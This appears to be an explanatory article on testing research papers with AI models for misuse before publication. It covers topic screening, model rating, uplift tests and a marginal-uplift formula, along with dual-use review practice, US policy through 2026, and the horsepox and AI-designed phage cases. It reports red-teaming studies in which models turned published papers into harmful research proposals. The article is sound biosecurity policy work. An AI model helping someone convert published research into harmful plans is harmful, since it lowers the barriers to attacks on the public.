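# Testing research papers with AI models for misuse before publication

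## What it means to test a paper for AI-assisted misuse

Pre-publication misuse testing is a proposed step in scientific publishing in which someone uses an AI model to find out whether a paper would help a person cause harm. The proposal responds to a change in who can use technical work. A paper on altering a microbe, or on breaking into a class of computer systems, used to be of practical help mainly to readers trained to follow it. Now a reader without that training can give the paper to an AI model, which can explain it, adapt it to other circumstances and combine it with other papers.

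In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) describe how open papers could contribute to misuse. The papers contain technical detail that language models can summarise, translate or adapt for people with little expertise. Commercial laboratory services may then let some of those people attempt work that was once beyond them. Anyone can check whether a paper contains such detail by reading it, but testing the later steps requires an experiment.

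In *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, Turner (2026), a data scientist who works on biosecurity, discussed a *Nature* paper on AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into molecular biology experiments. Turner thought such a laboratory could open up useful research but also lower the barriers to risky work. People still had to build and configure it, prepare its supplies and deal with some equipment failures, and the *Nature* paper gave no figure for how much it would help a novice. The most demanding kind of misuse test would produce that figure.

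### The terms

Dual-use research is done for a good purpose but has results that someone could also use to cause harm. Read loosely, this covers a great deal of science, so US policy defines a narrower class within the life sciences, dual use research of concern (DURC). *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, a RAND working paper by Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025), reproduces the 2024 US definition. That definition covers work that can reasonably be expected to yield knowledge or products that somebody could misapply, "with no, or only minor, modification", to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. The quoted phrase concerns how much work it would take to cause harm with a published result, and an AI model may do part of that work.

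A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Red-teaming means testing something by acting as an attacker, with permission, before real attackers can exploit it.

Uplift is how much a source of help increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task. The term comes from AI model testing. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the advantage a determined user gains from a model over the documents, search engines and ordinary software already available. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same definition for non-experts and weapons of mass destruction. Both works test a model, but here the paper is being tested, which changes what belongs in the comparison.

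### Topic screening, model rating and uplift tests

"Checking a paper for misuse" can refer to any of three procedures, which are easy to confuse because each can result in a flagged manuscript.

**Topic screening** checks whether a paper covers any of a set of listed subjects. The screener, a person or a computer, compares the text, often just the title and abstract, with a list of terms or questions and gives a yes or no. A person can do this in minutes, and a computer can do it much faster. One ready-made aid is the Dual-Use Quickscan from the Netherlands Biosecurity Office, which Greene, a researcher at the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific, recommended in a forum comment.

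The result of topic screening depends heavily on the keyword list. *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment* (2025) describes a keyword filter for cleaning the text used to train models. On CORD-19, a large collection of coronavirus papers, the filter removed 0.46% of records at its loosest setting, 20.87% at the middle one and 70.40% at the strictest. Keyword matching also cannot distinguish a history of an anthrax outbreak from a laboratory study of the bacterium, and it may miss a new method described in unfamiliar vocabulary. Topic screening shows what a paper is about, but not how much it would help someone cause harm.

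In **model rating**, the tester gives an AI model the paper and a set of written criteria, and the model returns a score on each, perhaps with a line of justification. Sharma and colleagues did this with bioRxiv preprints, using 17 criteria and a scale from 0 to 5. A rating can take context into account, so the outbreak history should score low. But the score is only a judgment, much like a referee's. Nobody has tried to use the paper, and a score of 4 does not correspond to any particular chance of harm. Sharma and colleagues say that their method detects the presence of information and that they did not test whether a model or its user could act on it.

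Red-teaming a paper comes closer to real use. In *Malicious Repurposing of Open Science Artefacts by Using Large Language Models*, Hashemi, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that models could turn 51 papers on language technology into harmful research proposals, and that the same models disagreed strongly when they judged the results. This is evidence that misuse of such papers is conceivable, but it doesn't show whether the models would have written equally good proposals without the papers. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly complain that reports on red-teaming AI models rarely include a baseline. Gupta and colleagues think red-teaming is useful for discovering that a danger exists, but do not think it can show by itself that a whole population of users gains from the model.

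In an **uplift test**, the tester picks a proxy task, meaning a safe task that calls for much the same skills as the harmful one. Some participants attempt it with the paper and others without. Graders who do not know which group produced which answer then score the results, and the tester compares the two groups' performance.

Someone testing a paper could borrow designs from studies of AI models. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least three conditions: people working alone with ordinary tools, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. The AI-alone condition is meant to show whether the person contributed anything or just passed on the AI's answer. To test a paper, the tester would run each of the two conditions that involve AI twice, once with the paper and once without it. The AI-alone condition would be much easier to run, since a computer can repeat it many times overnight,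 but it would miss what a person might add or get wrong.

Gupta and colleagues also distinguish between help with making a plan from scratch and help with improving an existing one. One of their groups planned without the model on the first day and revised with it on the second, while another had the model from the start. The same distinction applies to papers. A specialised result that is useless to a beginner may still solve the one problem a more advanced person is stuck on, and a test that recruited only beginners would miss this.

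Even a good uplift test is limited because it measures performance on a stand-in for the dangerous task. Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to show that performance on the stand-in predicts performance on similar tasks before anyone draws conclusions about the dangerous one. Turner's *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026) examines how far biosecurity evaluations of AI are from estimating real-world risk, and the problem would be at least as large for evaluations of papers. Small tests are also hard to interpret statistically, since finding no significant difference between a dozen people with the paper and a dozen without it is weak evidence that the paper is safe. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore ask for equivalence tests, in which researchers must show that any effect lies within limits they set beforehand.

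### Marginal uplift

The quantity that an uplift test of a paper should estimate is the paper's marginal uplift:

*marginal uplift = P(success with model, public literature and the paper) − P(success with model and public literature)*

P is probability, and "success" means completing the task. The model appears on both sides of the minus sign because an attacker today would have one whether or not the paper was published.

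As a harmless example, suppose amateur bakers are trying to make a gluten-free loaf that rises properly, and two new papers are relevant. Paper A is a plain, well-tested recipe. Paper B is a dense study of starch chemistry that few bakers could follow. The figures below are invented.

| What the bakers have | Success with paper A | Success with paper B |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only (no paper) | 20% | 20% |
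| Internet and the paper | 60% | 22% |
| Internet and an AI model (no paper) | 70% | 70% |
| Internet, an AI model and the paper | 72% | 95% |

A tester who leaves out the model finds that paper A adds 40 percentage points and paper B adds 2, and concludes that A is more powerful. The order reverses when the tester uses the model both with and without each paper. Paper A then adds 2 points, because the model could already work out a decent recipe without it, while paper B adds 25, because the model can turn its chemistry into instructions. A cruder mistake is to compare the bottom row with the top one, which attributes 52 points to paper A when 50 of them come from the model.

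A test without the model in its baseline may flag papers that no longer add anything to what the model already provides. It may also pass the kind of paper that prompted the proposal, which only experts could use until a model could interpret it.

The formula uses a difference, but for AI models Vaccaro and colleagues prefer a ratio, performance with AI divided by performance without it. A ratio is easy to read, and it becomes infinite when people could not do the task at all before, which the researchers treat as a warning that the model has created a new capability. But a rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from 40% to 80% both give a ratio of 2, while the differences are 1 and 40 percentage points. Multiplying the difference by the number of people likely to try gives the expected number of additional successes. For a harm on the scale of a pandemic, even a 1-point increase would matter a great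 deal. A careful tester would report both probabilities so that readers can calculate either measure.

Any figure for a paper's marginal uplift holds only for the task, group of people, model and date tested. A better model may reduce the uplift because it can work out the result without the paper, or increase it because it can make better use of the paper.

### Who could run a test, and when

Authors could test their own work before they show it to anyone, since they know it best and still have every option open. At present, some fill in a declaration. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), a paper on AI agents that do machine-learning research, includes a checklist with a question on safeguards for data or models with a high risk of misuse. The authors answered "not applicable" and gave a short reason, but this was a self-assessment with no experiment behind it. Authors who recognise a risk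 also do not always act on it. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) reviewed papers on AI agents built for hacking and found that 57% recognised the dual-use problem, while 15% reported specific countermeasures.

A university or research institute can step in earlier than any publisher. Under the framework of Atanda and colleagues, researchers assess the hazard when they propose a project, again within eight weeks of its start or by its midpoint, whichever comes first, and again at the end, before publication. The institution's leadership then decides what to do. An uplift test would fit best in the final assessment, when there is a manuscript to test.

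Journals receive the paper later but usually have weeks or months to consider it. Under its policy *Dual Use Research of Concern*, the publisher Springer may take expert advice and require a separate peer review for dual-use risk alone. Test results could go to those reviewers. But by then the paper may already be public on a preprint server, a site that posts papers before peer review.

Preprint servers have little time to test papers. bioRxiv (2022), the main server for biology, put its usual screening time at 24 to 48 hours. That is enough for topic screening and model rating, and perhaps for an automated uplift test, but not for a trial with human participants. The prominent servers are few enough to act together. Laboratory Equipment's *Biosecurity in the Age of Open Science* reported a proposal by James Smith and Jonas Sandbrink of the University of Oxford that when one server flags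 a paper, the others could agree not to post it before peer review. Without an agreement of this kind, authors turned away by one server can try another.

An outside body could also run the tests. Vaccaro and colleagues want national AI safety institutes to review the designs of uplift studies on models and to keep the sensitive protocols in controlled storage. A similar body could test papers for journals that lack both the staff and the secure facilities, if authors were willing to let their unpublished manuscripts be shared outside the journal.

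### What could follow from a flag

Whoever runs the test, a flag leaves a choice among several outcomes:

- **Publish unchanged.** The flag was mistaken, or the benefits outweigh the risk.
- **Edit.** The authors take out or generalise details that the scientific claim does not need.
- **Restrict part of the paper.** Atanda and colleagues recommend this for middling risks: publish the results, and withhold the hazardous methods or data. Under tiered access, vetted applicants can still obtain the withheld part. Sharma and colleagues suggest open abstracts with detailed methods for authenticated researchers only, an arrangement that some genomic databases already use.
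- **Delay.** The server or journal holds the paper until peer review is complete, or until those at risk have had time to prepare.
- **Refuse.** The journal or server declines the paper. The authors may still share it privately with people who need it, which Atanda and colleagues recommend for major risks.

An institution that reviews a project at the proposal stage can also decide not to do the research. Springer reserves the right to correct, retract or remove a paper after publication, but readers may have copies by then.

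An uplift test measures only how much a paper would help an attacker. Someone still has to weigh that against the paper's benefits to medicine, defence or other research before deciding whether to publish it.

### Current practice

Human screening is established. bioRxiv and medRxiv send possible dual-use research of concern (DURC) to dedicated human experts and do not let automated tools alone decide the outcome of a submission, according to openRxiv's *How we’re approaching AI at bioRxiv and medRxiv* (October 2026).

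Publishers already use AI to screen manuscripts in bulk, but for other purposes. MDPI announced in June 2026, in *MDPI rolls out AI-powered ethics checks across all submissions*, that its system screens around 2,000 submissions a day. The announcement lists checks for problems such as fabricated papers, invented references and manipulated peer review, but none for misuse of the research. Adding a model rating for misuse to a system like this looks technically easy. It would be harder for editors to decide what to do with the papers it flagged.

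Researchers have so far used model rating and red-teaming in studies of papers that were already public. Uplift tests are an established, if uneven, part of how developers assess AI models. Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, ran theirs before a model's release. As of early December 2026, no journal or preprint server appears to run such tests on submitted papers.

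## How life-science papers are reviewed for dual use now

Reviewers check life-science papers for dual use by reading the manuscript and discussing it with colleagues. Each journal decides whether to look for potential misuse, which papers to set aside and whom to consult. Governments aim their rules mainly at grant applications and laboratories, where experiments can still be changed, and leave publication largely to editors.

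### The 2003 statement and the 2004 report

After the 11 September 2001 attacks and the anthrax letters that followed, scientists and politicians began to ask whether journals were printing material that terrorists could use. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM), which publishes some of the main microbiology journals, urged the US National Academy of Sciences to bring editors and security experts together. The Academy hosted an open workshop in Washington on 9 January 2003, and a smaller group met the next day to work out an approach. The meetings led to the *Preamble Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003).

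The signers agreed on four points. Journals should publish enough detail for other scientists to reproduce a result. Editors should deal responsibly with security issues in the papers they receive. Journals should design a process for reviewing papers that raise these issues. If an editor concludes that the potential harm of publication outweighs the potential benefit to society, the authors should modify the paper or the journal should not publish it.

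The first and last of these are hard to reconcile, because the detail that lets a scientist repeat an experiment may also be what an attacker needs. The signers gave no rule for choosing between them. Nearly everyone at the meeting believed some information was too dangerous to publish, but they admitted they could not yet "capture it with lists or definitions".

Park, in *New standards for publication of sensitive research*, reported that the statement was released in Denver on 15 February. Only about half of the 32 signers were journal editors, though Park described them all that way. The non-editors included officials from the White House science office and the Department of Energy, and the director of the American Library Association's Office for Intellectual Freedom. Some people saw the statement as a way to head off heavy-handed government regulation, according to Hagmann, in *Scientific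 publishers consider censoring "dangerous" research*. The commitment was voluntary and did not bind journals whose editors had not signed. The signers also recognised that scientists share results at seminars, at meetings and by "electronic posting", which journals do not control.

In 2004, a committee of the US National Academies published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*. Its chair was Gerald Fink of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who had signed the editors' statement the year before. *Dual dual-use research of concern* explains that the Academies set up the committee because no national or international body had the authority to evaluate proposed research of this kind. The committee named seven "experiments of concern": those that would make a vaccine ineffective, give a microbe resistance to useful drugs, make it more virulent, help it spread, change which species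 it infects, help it escape detection, or make it usable as a weapon.

*Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* lists several other organisations that took up the idea. The World Health Organization and the American Medical Association called for similar reviews, and in 2005 three large British funders began to check grant applications for potential misuse. The US government followed one of the committee's recommendations and created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts. But *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* also points out that organisations gave the public little explanation of how they carried out such assessments or how others could.

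### US policy up to 2025

Under a 1985 US presidential directive, scientists may freely publish the results of fundamental research, even worrying ones, unless the government classifies them. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* describes this as an all-or-nothing choice, because the government cannot have a paper redacted unless export controls apply. It adds that classifying work already done in an open laboratory is impractical.

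Later US rules focused on research before it reached an editor. Policies from 2012 and 2014 covered projects that combined a listed microbe or toxin with a listed type of experiment. The 2014 policy (Federal Register, 2014) gave much of the work to universities and other institutions, on the ground that they know their own laboratories best. A 2017 policy dealt with potential pandemic pathogens. The aim at this stage was to manage research rather than stop it. A guide to the DURC policy, quoted by Greene, Brink and colleagues (2023) in *The Biorisk Management Casebook*, stated the expectation that institutions could mitigate most of the risks and that scientists would still do the research.

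In 2024 the government combined these rules into one policy with two categories. Category 1 was DURC. Category 2 was research on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, meaning work that could make a pathogen more able to cause a pandemic. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, told researchers to assess their projects against both categories at the proposal stage and continuously afterwards. COGR, an association of research universities, expected that institutions would have to evaluate substantially more projects. Institutions would also have to make their review processes public.

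NIH planned to apply the 2024 policy from 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed an executive order on the safety of biological research that led to the policy's replacement. In June NIH announced that it would end support for dangerous gain-of-function research in certain foreign countries and suspend funding for other such research.

### The policy of July 2026

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces the 2024 policy and the older DURC and pandemic-pathogen rules. The replacement took more than fourteen months. It is dated 20 July, and officials released it on 28 July.

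The policy prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research. A project counts as DGOF research if it seeks, achieves or runs a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes in a biological agent, and could cause "significant negative societal consequences". Five of the outcomes largely match the 2004 list: making the agent more harmful, weakening immunity or vaccines against it, helping it resist treatment or avoid detection, making it spread more easily, and changing the species or tissues it infects. The other two are making a host population more susceptible and bringing back an eradicated or extinct agent.

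A lower class, called potential DGOF research, covers work that could lead to one of the same outcomes. An agency may fund such a project only after a new independent body has reviewed it and made a recommendation. That body may also audit up to a quarter of applicants' declarations that their work falls outside the definitions.

The older rules depended on lists of agents. The new definition covers any microorganism or infectious material that can cause disease or certain other kinds of damage, and its authors call this a move to a "risk-based approach". Scientists can no longer tell whether the rules cover their work just by looking up a microbe's name. Some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear that the vague wording will complicate the rules, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

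**The publication clause.** Publication takes up three sentences of the twelve-page document:

- **Authors.** If an outlet advises authors to identify covered research in their cover letters, the principal investigator and coauthors "will describe" the precautions they took. They will also describe any measures against information risks that the funder required, and the status of their institution's review.
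- **Outlets.** Publication outlets "should consider establishing review procedures" for potential DGOF research.
- **Editors.** When a journal receives a manuscript on potential DGOF research, its editors "could consider" more stringent review and oversight than ordinary peer review.

Only the authors have a duty here, and only if the outlet raises the subject. A journal whose instructions don't mention it may receive a manuscript from a federally funded laboratory without any information about its review history. Investigators, research institutions and funding agencies must comply with the policy, but publishers are not on the list. The penalties, which include up to five years without federal life-science funding, fall on researchers and institutions, so a journal that ignored both suggestions would face no consequence under the policy.

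The two suggestions also mention only *potential* DGOF research, so they don't cover work that clearly meets the full definition. Federal money cannot pay for such work, but a scientist with private or foreign funding could still do it and submit a paper. An editor would presumably treat that paper at least as strictly as one on potential DGOF research.

Publishers could be involved earlier. A team proposing potential DGOF research must write a risk mitigation plan, and one suggested safeguard is "disclosure to journal publishers ahead of manuscript submission". A journal that learned of a project months in advance would have time to find suitable reviewers or arrange an uplift test. Few journals probably have a procedure for receiving such a notice, and the policy does not describe one.

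**Computational work.** The U.S. government policy generally exempts purely computational research, even when researchers use it to design new forms of biological agents. The exemption does not apply if the work involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government has listed as being of concern. The policy also covers a proposal to make or modify an agent in the laboratory if the agent would meet the policy's definitions, even if the design came from a computer. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* notes that the administration chose to set up an interagency group to monitor developments in AI and biology instead of prohibiting funding for biological research that uses AI.

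As a result, a paper describing a design tool or a set of computed designs may reach a journal without any institutional review for dual use. An AI model might also help a reader most with this kind of paper, since both the input and the output are digital.

Agencies had until 18 October to set up the independent review body and until 17 November to issue guidance to research institutions. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to form their own review committees. In a notice of 28 July, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH said that projects already flagged as potential DGOF research would stay on hold until its own requirements were ready. NIH's web page *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* still gave the same message in early September.

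CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported that implementation would come in mid-November. NIH appears to have issued no further guidance by early December, although an agency could have sent some to institutions without much publicity. In any case, the guidance is for funders and institutions, and the policy does not require anyone to explain to editors what "more stringent" review should involve.

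### How a journal handles a flagged manuscript

ASM has one of the better documented procedures. Gordon, Casini and colleagues (2023), in *Biorisk Management Case Study*, and Greene and colleagues describe how it worked in early 2023, when the society had 16 journals. Put together, their accounts give these steps:

1. The authors declare any potential dual-use concerns in their cover letter.
2. Software searches the manuscript for words and phrases of concern, including the names on the federal list of select agents and toxins, which are microbes and poisons under special US controls.
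3. Separately, a person goes through a set of questions about the paper's dual-use potential.
4. If either check raises a concern, the editor-in-chief examines the manuscript.
5. The editor-in-chief may then consult a committee whose members include current and former members of the NSABB.
6. The journal decides what to do, which may mean publishing the paper with an editorial that discusses it.

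The first steps screen papers by topic, and ASM designed them to be "rapid and unobtrusive". All later steps depend on the judgment of a few well-informed people. Few publishers could assemble a similar committee, though ASM has offered its process as a model and argued that such policies should apply across scientific publishing.

The editors of *Science*, by contrast, consider scientific merit first and security only afterwards, consulting outside biosecurity experts when needed. This saves them from assessing the risks of papers they will reject anyway. However, they can reject a weak but hazardous paper without anyone having examined its risks, and the authors can then submit it elsewhere.

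Springer puts more of the work on authors. Under *Dual Use Research of Concern*, authors in places with relevant regulations should disclose whether their study is subject to them. If it is, the manuscript should name the authority that approved the work and give the reference number. An editor can easily check that number, but it helps only where a regulator exists, and it gives the editor no information about studies outside the rules.

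ASM and *Science* both used the US government's definition of DURC to pick out manuscripts, at least in 2023. The policy behind that definition is no longer in force. The journals can keep using the old definition, which may well be clearer than the new one, but a paper could then pass a journal's screen despite meeting the federal definition of potential DGOF research.

Greene and colleagues also studied how the in-depth discussions work, through detailed case studies of eight organisations, including ASM, *Science*, a US university and government offices in Denmark and the Netherlands, and interviews with people at 12 others. Every case-study organisation that did in-depth review used informal conversation in small groups, and none described a standard form for it. All eight judged risk qualitatively, and none mentioned a common unit such as expected lives endangered.

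None of the eight organisations routinely and explicitly weighed the benefits of research against its risks, although the editors in 2003 had made that comparison the basis for refusing a paper. Some said they were badly placed to make it. A publisher, for example, sees only the finished manuscript.

The researchers started from a list of 380 organisations, found some evidence of a biorisk practice at 52, approached 33 and heard back from 22. Those 22 are probably among the more careful, because an organisation with no procedure, or an embarrassing one, had little reason to take part.

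An uplift test would give such a committee a measurement, which it now lacks. But reviewers who have never quantified risk would have to either set a threshold before the result could affect their decision or treat the figure as one more point to discuss.

### How many papers journals flag and refuse

Refusals are very rare. According to Gordon and colleagues, ASM's journals had never rejected or redacted a manuscript over dual-use concerns up to February 2023. Their summary of the case study does not give the number of manuscripts flagged, so it does not show whether the committee had approved hundreds of worrying papers or had rarely met.

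*A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* reports that editors have almost always chosen to publish gain-of-function papers in full. They usually asked the authors for more detail about safety and security measures, and often ran an editorial on the scientific value of the work. *COVID‐19 and the boundaries of open science and innovation* states that journals and reviewers hardly ever reject a submission on biosafety or biosecurity grounds.

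Even the best-known disputes ended in publication, after the editors, committees or advisory boards involved decided in favour of it. The cases listed in *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* are the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, work on two strains of bird flu (including the H5N1 papers that the NSABB at first wanted redacted), and the synthesis of horsepox virus.

Editors sometimes get changes made without rejecting a paper. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* reports that they have persuaded authors to redact or modify details on several occasions, and that the journal is often the last check before publication. These cases don't appear in counts of rejected papers, and the public never sees most of them.

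The best figures on flagging dual-use manuscripts come from an old survey. David Resnik and colleagues at the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences wrote to a random sample of 400 life-science journals, and 155 replied. *One Study, Two Paths* reports that 7.7% of those (about 12 journals) had a written policy on dual-use manuscripts and 5.8% (about 9) had reviewed such a manuscript in the previous five years.

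Some of the replies suggest that editors might not have recognised a dual-use paper if they had received one. One editor had reviewed manuscripts that turned out to be dual-use but had never heard the term. Another seemed to think a dual-use policy meant using two methods of peer review. *Environmental Health Perspectives*, which published the account, had begun checking its own submissions for dual use only in 2009.

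Written policies have since become more common at leading life-science journals, but they are still rarer at AI journals, which may receive computational work with biological uses. Nobody seems to collect figures across journals on how many manuscripts editors flag, change, delay or refuse.

The lack of refusals could mean that dangerous papers are rare, that authors and editors settle problems before a formal decision, or that editors are reluctant to turn down good science over a harm they cannot measure. The published figures are consistent with all three explanations. They also provide no baseline for an AI-based test. If a model flagged 2% of a journal's submissions, the editors could compare that rate only with their own memory of earlier submissions.

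### Review at preprint servers

In 2017, *Preprinting Microbiology* called on preprint servers to match the screening procedures and oversight committees of traditional microbiology journals and to be open about their policies.

openRxiv, the organisation that runs bioRxiv and medRxiv, set out its present approach on 20 October 2026. The human experts who screen potential DURC also check *in silico* work, meaning work done on a computer, where it carries potential biosecurity risks. The largest preprint server in biology therefore checks a kind of research that the US policy of July 2026 mostly exempts. openRxiv has also formed a working group on in silico research and consulted it, along with scientific and medical advisers, on its approach to AI.

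Staff, not automated tools, make the final decisions. Authors may appeal if they think staff declined their work by mistake, and openRxiv promises to re-evaluate its tools regularly so that they do not wrongly flag papers as out of scope. These commitments apply to screening in general. openRxiv did not explain who would hear an appeal about a biosecurity decision, or how much of the experts' reasoning the authors would see. An overly specific explanation could itself point to the hazard.

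openRxiv sometimes decides that research is "better shared after peer review rather than as a preprint". This is a moderate measure, since the authors can still publish, only later. How much it improves security depends on how the journal reviews the paper. If the authors choose ASM, a committee with NSABB experience may read it. At a journal with no dual-use policy, the referees may check the statistics and controls while nobody considers misuse. openRxiv gave no figures for how many papers its experts examine or hold back.

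### Two papers that passed between outlets

Greene and colleagues note that any single publisher has limited influence, because researchers can turn to organisations with less stringent review. At a meeting described in Science Editor, the magazine of the Council of Science Editors, participants discussed whether the editors of one journal should contact another about a rejected paper, and left this to be decided case by case. Almost all of them thought a single framework for all journals would be problematic.

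In January 2018 *PLOS ONE* published a paper in which Ryan Noyce, Seth Lederman and David Evans described synthesizing horsepox virus, which scientists believed to be extinct in nature, and presented it as a possible vaccine. Critics feared that the paper would make it easier to recreate smallpox, which is caused by a related virus.

Other journals declined the manuscript before *PLOS ONE* accepted it. *Science* reportedly did so partly because its editors saw too little new biology to justify the burden of a dual-use review. That objection mattered less at *PLOS ONE*, which selects papers for sound methods, whether or not they are of wide interest. The journal's own dual-use committee considered the manuscript and supported publication.

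*PLOS ONE* did review the paper, so this was not a case of strict journals stopping a dangerous paper and a lax one publishing it. The gap was in the information passed from one journal to the next. A rejection for lack of novelty can hide a security concern, and the next editor has no right to see the earlier correspondence. Each journal also judged the paper independently, so it needed only one acceptance to be published.

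The 2026 US policy would have affected this case less than its wording suggests. The synthesis of an extinct virus matches the last of the seven outcomes almost exactly, although officials would also have had to weigh the possible benefit of a vaccine. But a company had funded the research and the laboratory was in Canada, so there was no US grant to refuse. If the university had also held US federal grants for other life-science work, it would have had to report the project to its main US funder. The journal would still have decided whether to publish.

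**AI-designed bacteriophages.** In mid-September 2025, Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues at Stanford University and the Arc Institute posted a preprint on bioRxiv describing how they had used AI models to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Some of the designs produced working viruses in the laboratory. *Science* published the paper in August 2026.

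The authors described their own safeguards in the preprint. The developers of the underlying models had excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants from the original training data, and the team did its laboratory work with bacteria that do not cause disease. Both bioRxiv and *Science* had procedures that could have applied, but neither appears to have published an account of any dual-use review of the paper. The openRxiv statement dates from thirteen months after the preprint, so it cannot show how bioRxiv's screeners handled this paper.

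List-based screening is poorly suited to this case because a phage that attacks a harmless bacterium is not on any list of dangerous agents. Phages may also be useful against antibiotic-resistant infections. Any dual-use concern is about whether someone could apply the method to other kinds of virus. A keyword filter cannot determine this, but a specialist or a well-designed uplift test might.

The 2026 policy would not cover the computer design in such a project unless a listed foreign party took part. It would cover making the phages only if that work met the DGOF or potential DGOF definition, which seems unlikely for viruses of this type.

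The order of publication matters more here than it did for horsepox. If the reviewers at *Science* had found a detail that ought to be removed, the authors could have cut it from the final article, but the preprint containing it would already have been public for most of a year. Anyone could have saved a copy by then or given it to an AI model.

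## The case for testing papers before release

Nobody can recall a paper once readers have copied it, so supporters of testing conclude that a check can prevent misuse only if it comes before release.

Sharma and colleagues accept that regulation, biosafety rules and the need for laboratory skill still make it harder for a reader to carry out a dangerous experiment, but they argue that these obstacles take effect only after the information has begun to spread. They think the information itself is the only place to apply safeguards both before publication and on a large scale.

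Evo, an AI model for genomes, shows how quickly a precaution can fail after release. Its developers left viruses that infect animals and plants out of its training data, then published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works. Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues (2024) report in *AI and biosecurity* that other scientists took only weeks to train the published model further on viruses that infect humans. Those viruses belonged to a harmless family, but the Evo team could no longer enforce its exclusion.

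On this view, AI also makes a mistaken release worse because it lets more people use the paper. Sharma and colleagues hold this premise, and at least one leading developer takes it seriously. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes identifying, measuring and reducing malicious use of its models as a key part of the company's work. The danger can also grow after publication. In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Andreas Happe and Jürgen Cito of TU Wien point out that a published hacking agent becomes more harmful as the AI models that drive it improve, without any further work by its authors. Only two of the 54 papers they studied acknowledged this. An editor who approves such a paper today is also approving its use with the models of 2028, which neither a test nor a referee's judgment can cover.

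Ordinary peer review is a poor way to find these problems. Editors choose referees who know the subject and can judge whether the methods support the conclusions. Few journals ask referees to look for misuse by picking a harmful goal and working out what the paper would contribute to it. Authors may not do this either. *Enhancing biosecurity with language models*, an early 2024 report based on interviews with nine biosecurity professionals, suggests that many biologists may not seriously think through dual-use concerns. Even among the 54 hacking papers, only 17 listed attackers as people their work would affect.

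The volume of submissions is another reason to test papers with models. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025) reports that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, received over 21,500 submissions in 2025, more than double its 2022 total and far more than the available expert reviewers could handle. AI systems that write papers will add to the load. In *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) warn that machines can already produce plausible manuscripts faster than people can evaluate them. A model can at least look at every submission and pick out some for a committee like the one at ASM, which cannot read them all.

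An uplift test might also show which part of a paper helps with misuse. The tester could remove one passage at a time and repeat the comparison. If removing a single paragraph of method eliminates the model's advantage and the scientific claim still stands, the authors could cut that paragraph and publish the rest. Without a test, a nervous editor might hold back the whole paper. A test could also clear a paper that only sounds alarming. Nobody appears to have tried this on a manuscript under review, so these benefits are still hypothetical.

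### What people have proposed so far

Sharma and colleagues recommend four measures:

1. Preprint servers could let authors declare dual-use content by ticking structured boxes, so that others can filter papers without an editor having to act as gatekeeper.
2. Journals could use tiered access for detailed methods.
3. Funders could ask for a short dual-use self-assessment in grant applications for high-consequence research.
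4. Institutional biosafety committees, which oversee laboratory work at universities, could use simple screening software to decide which submissions experts should read first.

None of this needs a new law or treaty. The researchers add that if the main servers, funders and journals labelled papers in the same format, scientists would adapt to it whatever their country's policy.

These requests are modest. The measure for preprint servers depends on authors, and the one involving screening software is for biosafety committees. The researchers also call more generally for servers to monitor titles and abstracts for dual-use content, but they don't ask anyone to refuse papers, and they say restricting open science is not the solution.

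An earlier proposal, posted on an online forum, suggested asking preprint servers what they needed to turn away dual-use papers and then providing it. Its author guessed that the servers were willing to reject such papers but lacked reviewers, software or funds. A comment under the post quoted Greene, who thought that arXiv could do a lot to establish a norm against publishing dual-use biology and that the difficulties of screening large numbers of papers could be overcome. One reader replied that even an unsuccessful attempt would show where screening fails. Another warned that detailed public criteria for rejection could point attackers towards the topics experts fear most.

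*Enhancing biosecurity with language models* comes closest to suggesting testing with a model. It describes a tool that would red-team research proposals and, where possible, suggest safer ways to do the work. It presents grant applications as a natural place to use the tool, but says the tool must not give anyone ideas for an attack.

Jimenez and colleagues also call for red-teaming, but of AI research agents with access to biological, chemical or hacking tools. For journals, they suggest automated checks of code, data, statistics and citations, but don't include checks for misuse.

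As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a proposal to run frontier models on finished manuscripts to measure how much the manuscripts would help an attacker. The full practice is an extrapolation from the proposals above and from how developers test AI models, so nobody has yet had to defend details such as how much uplift would be too much.

### What authors' own declarations miss

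The existing alternative to a test is to ask the authors. Between 2017 and 2019, a group of journals piloted the Materials Design Analysis Reporting framework, which had authors describe any dual-use oversight in a free-text box. Sharma and colleagues criticise it for leaving the whole burden on authors at the time of publication and for giving them no structure for explaining how they had assessed the risk. The tick boxes they propose would provide that structure but still leave the burden on authors.

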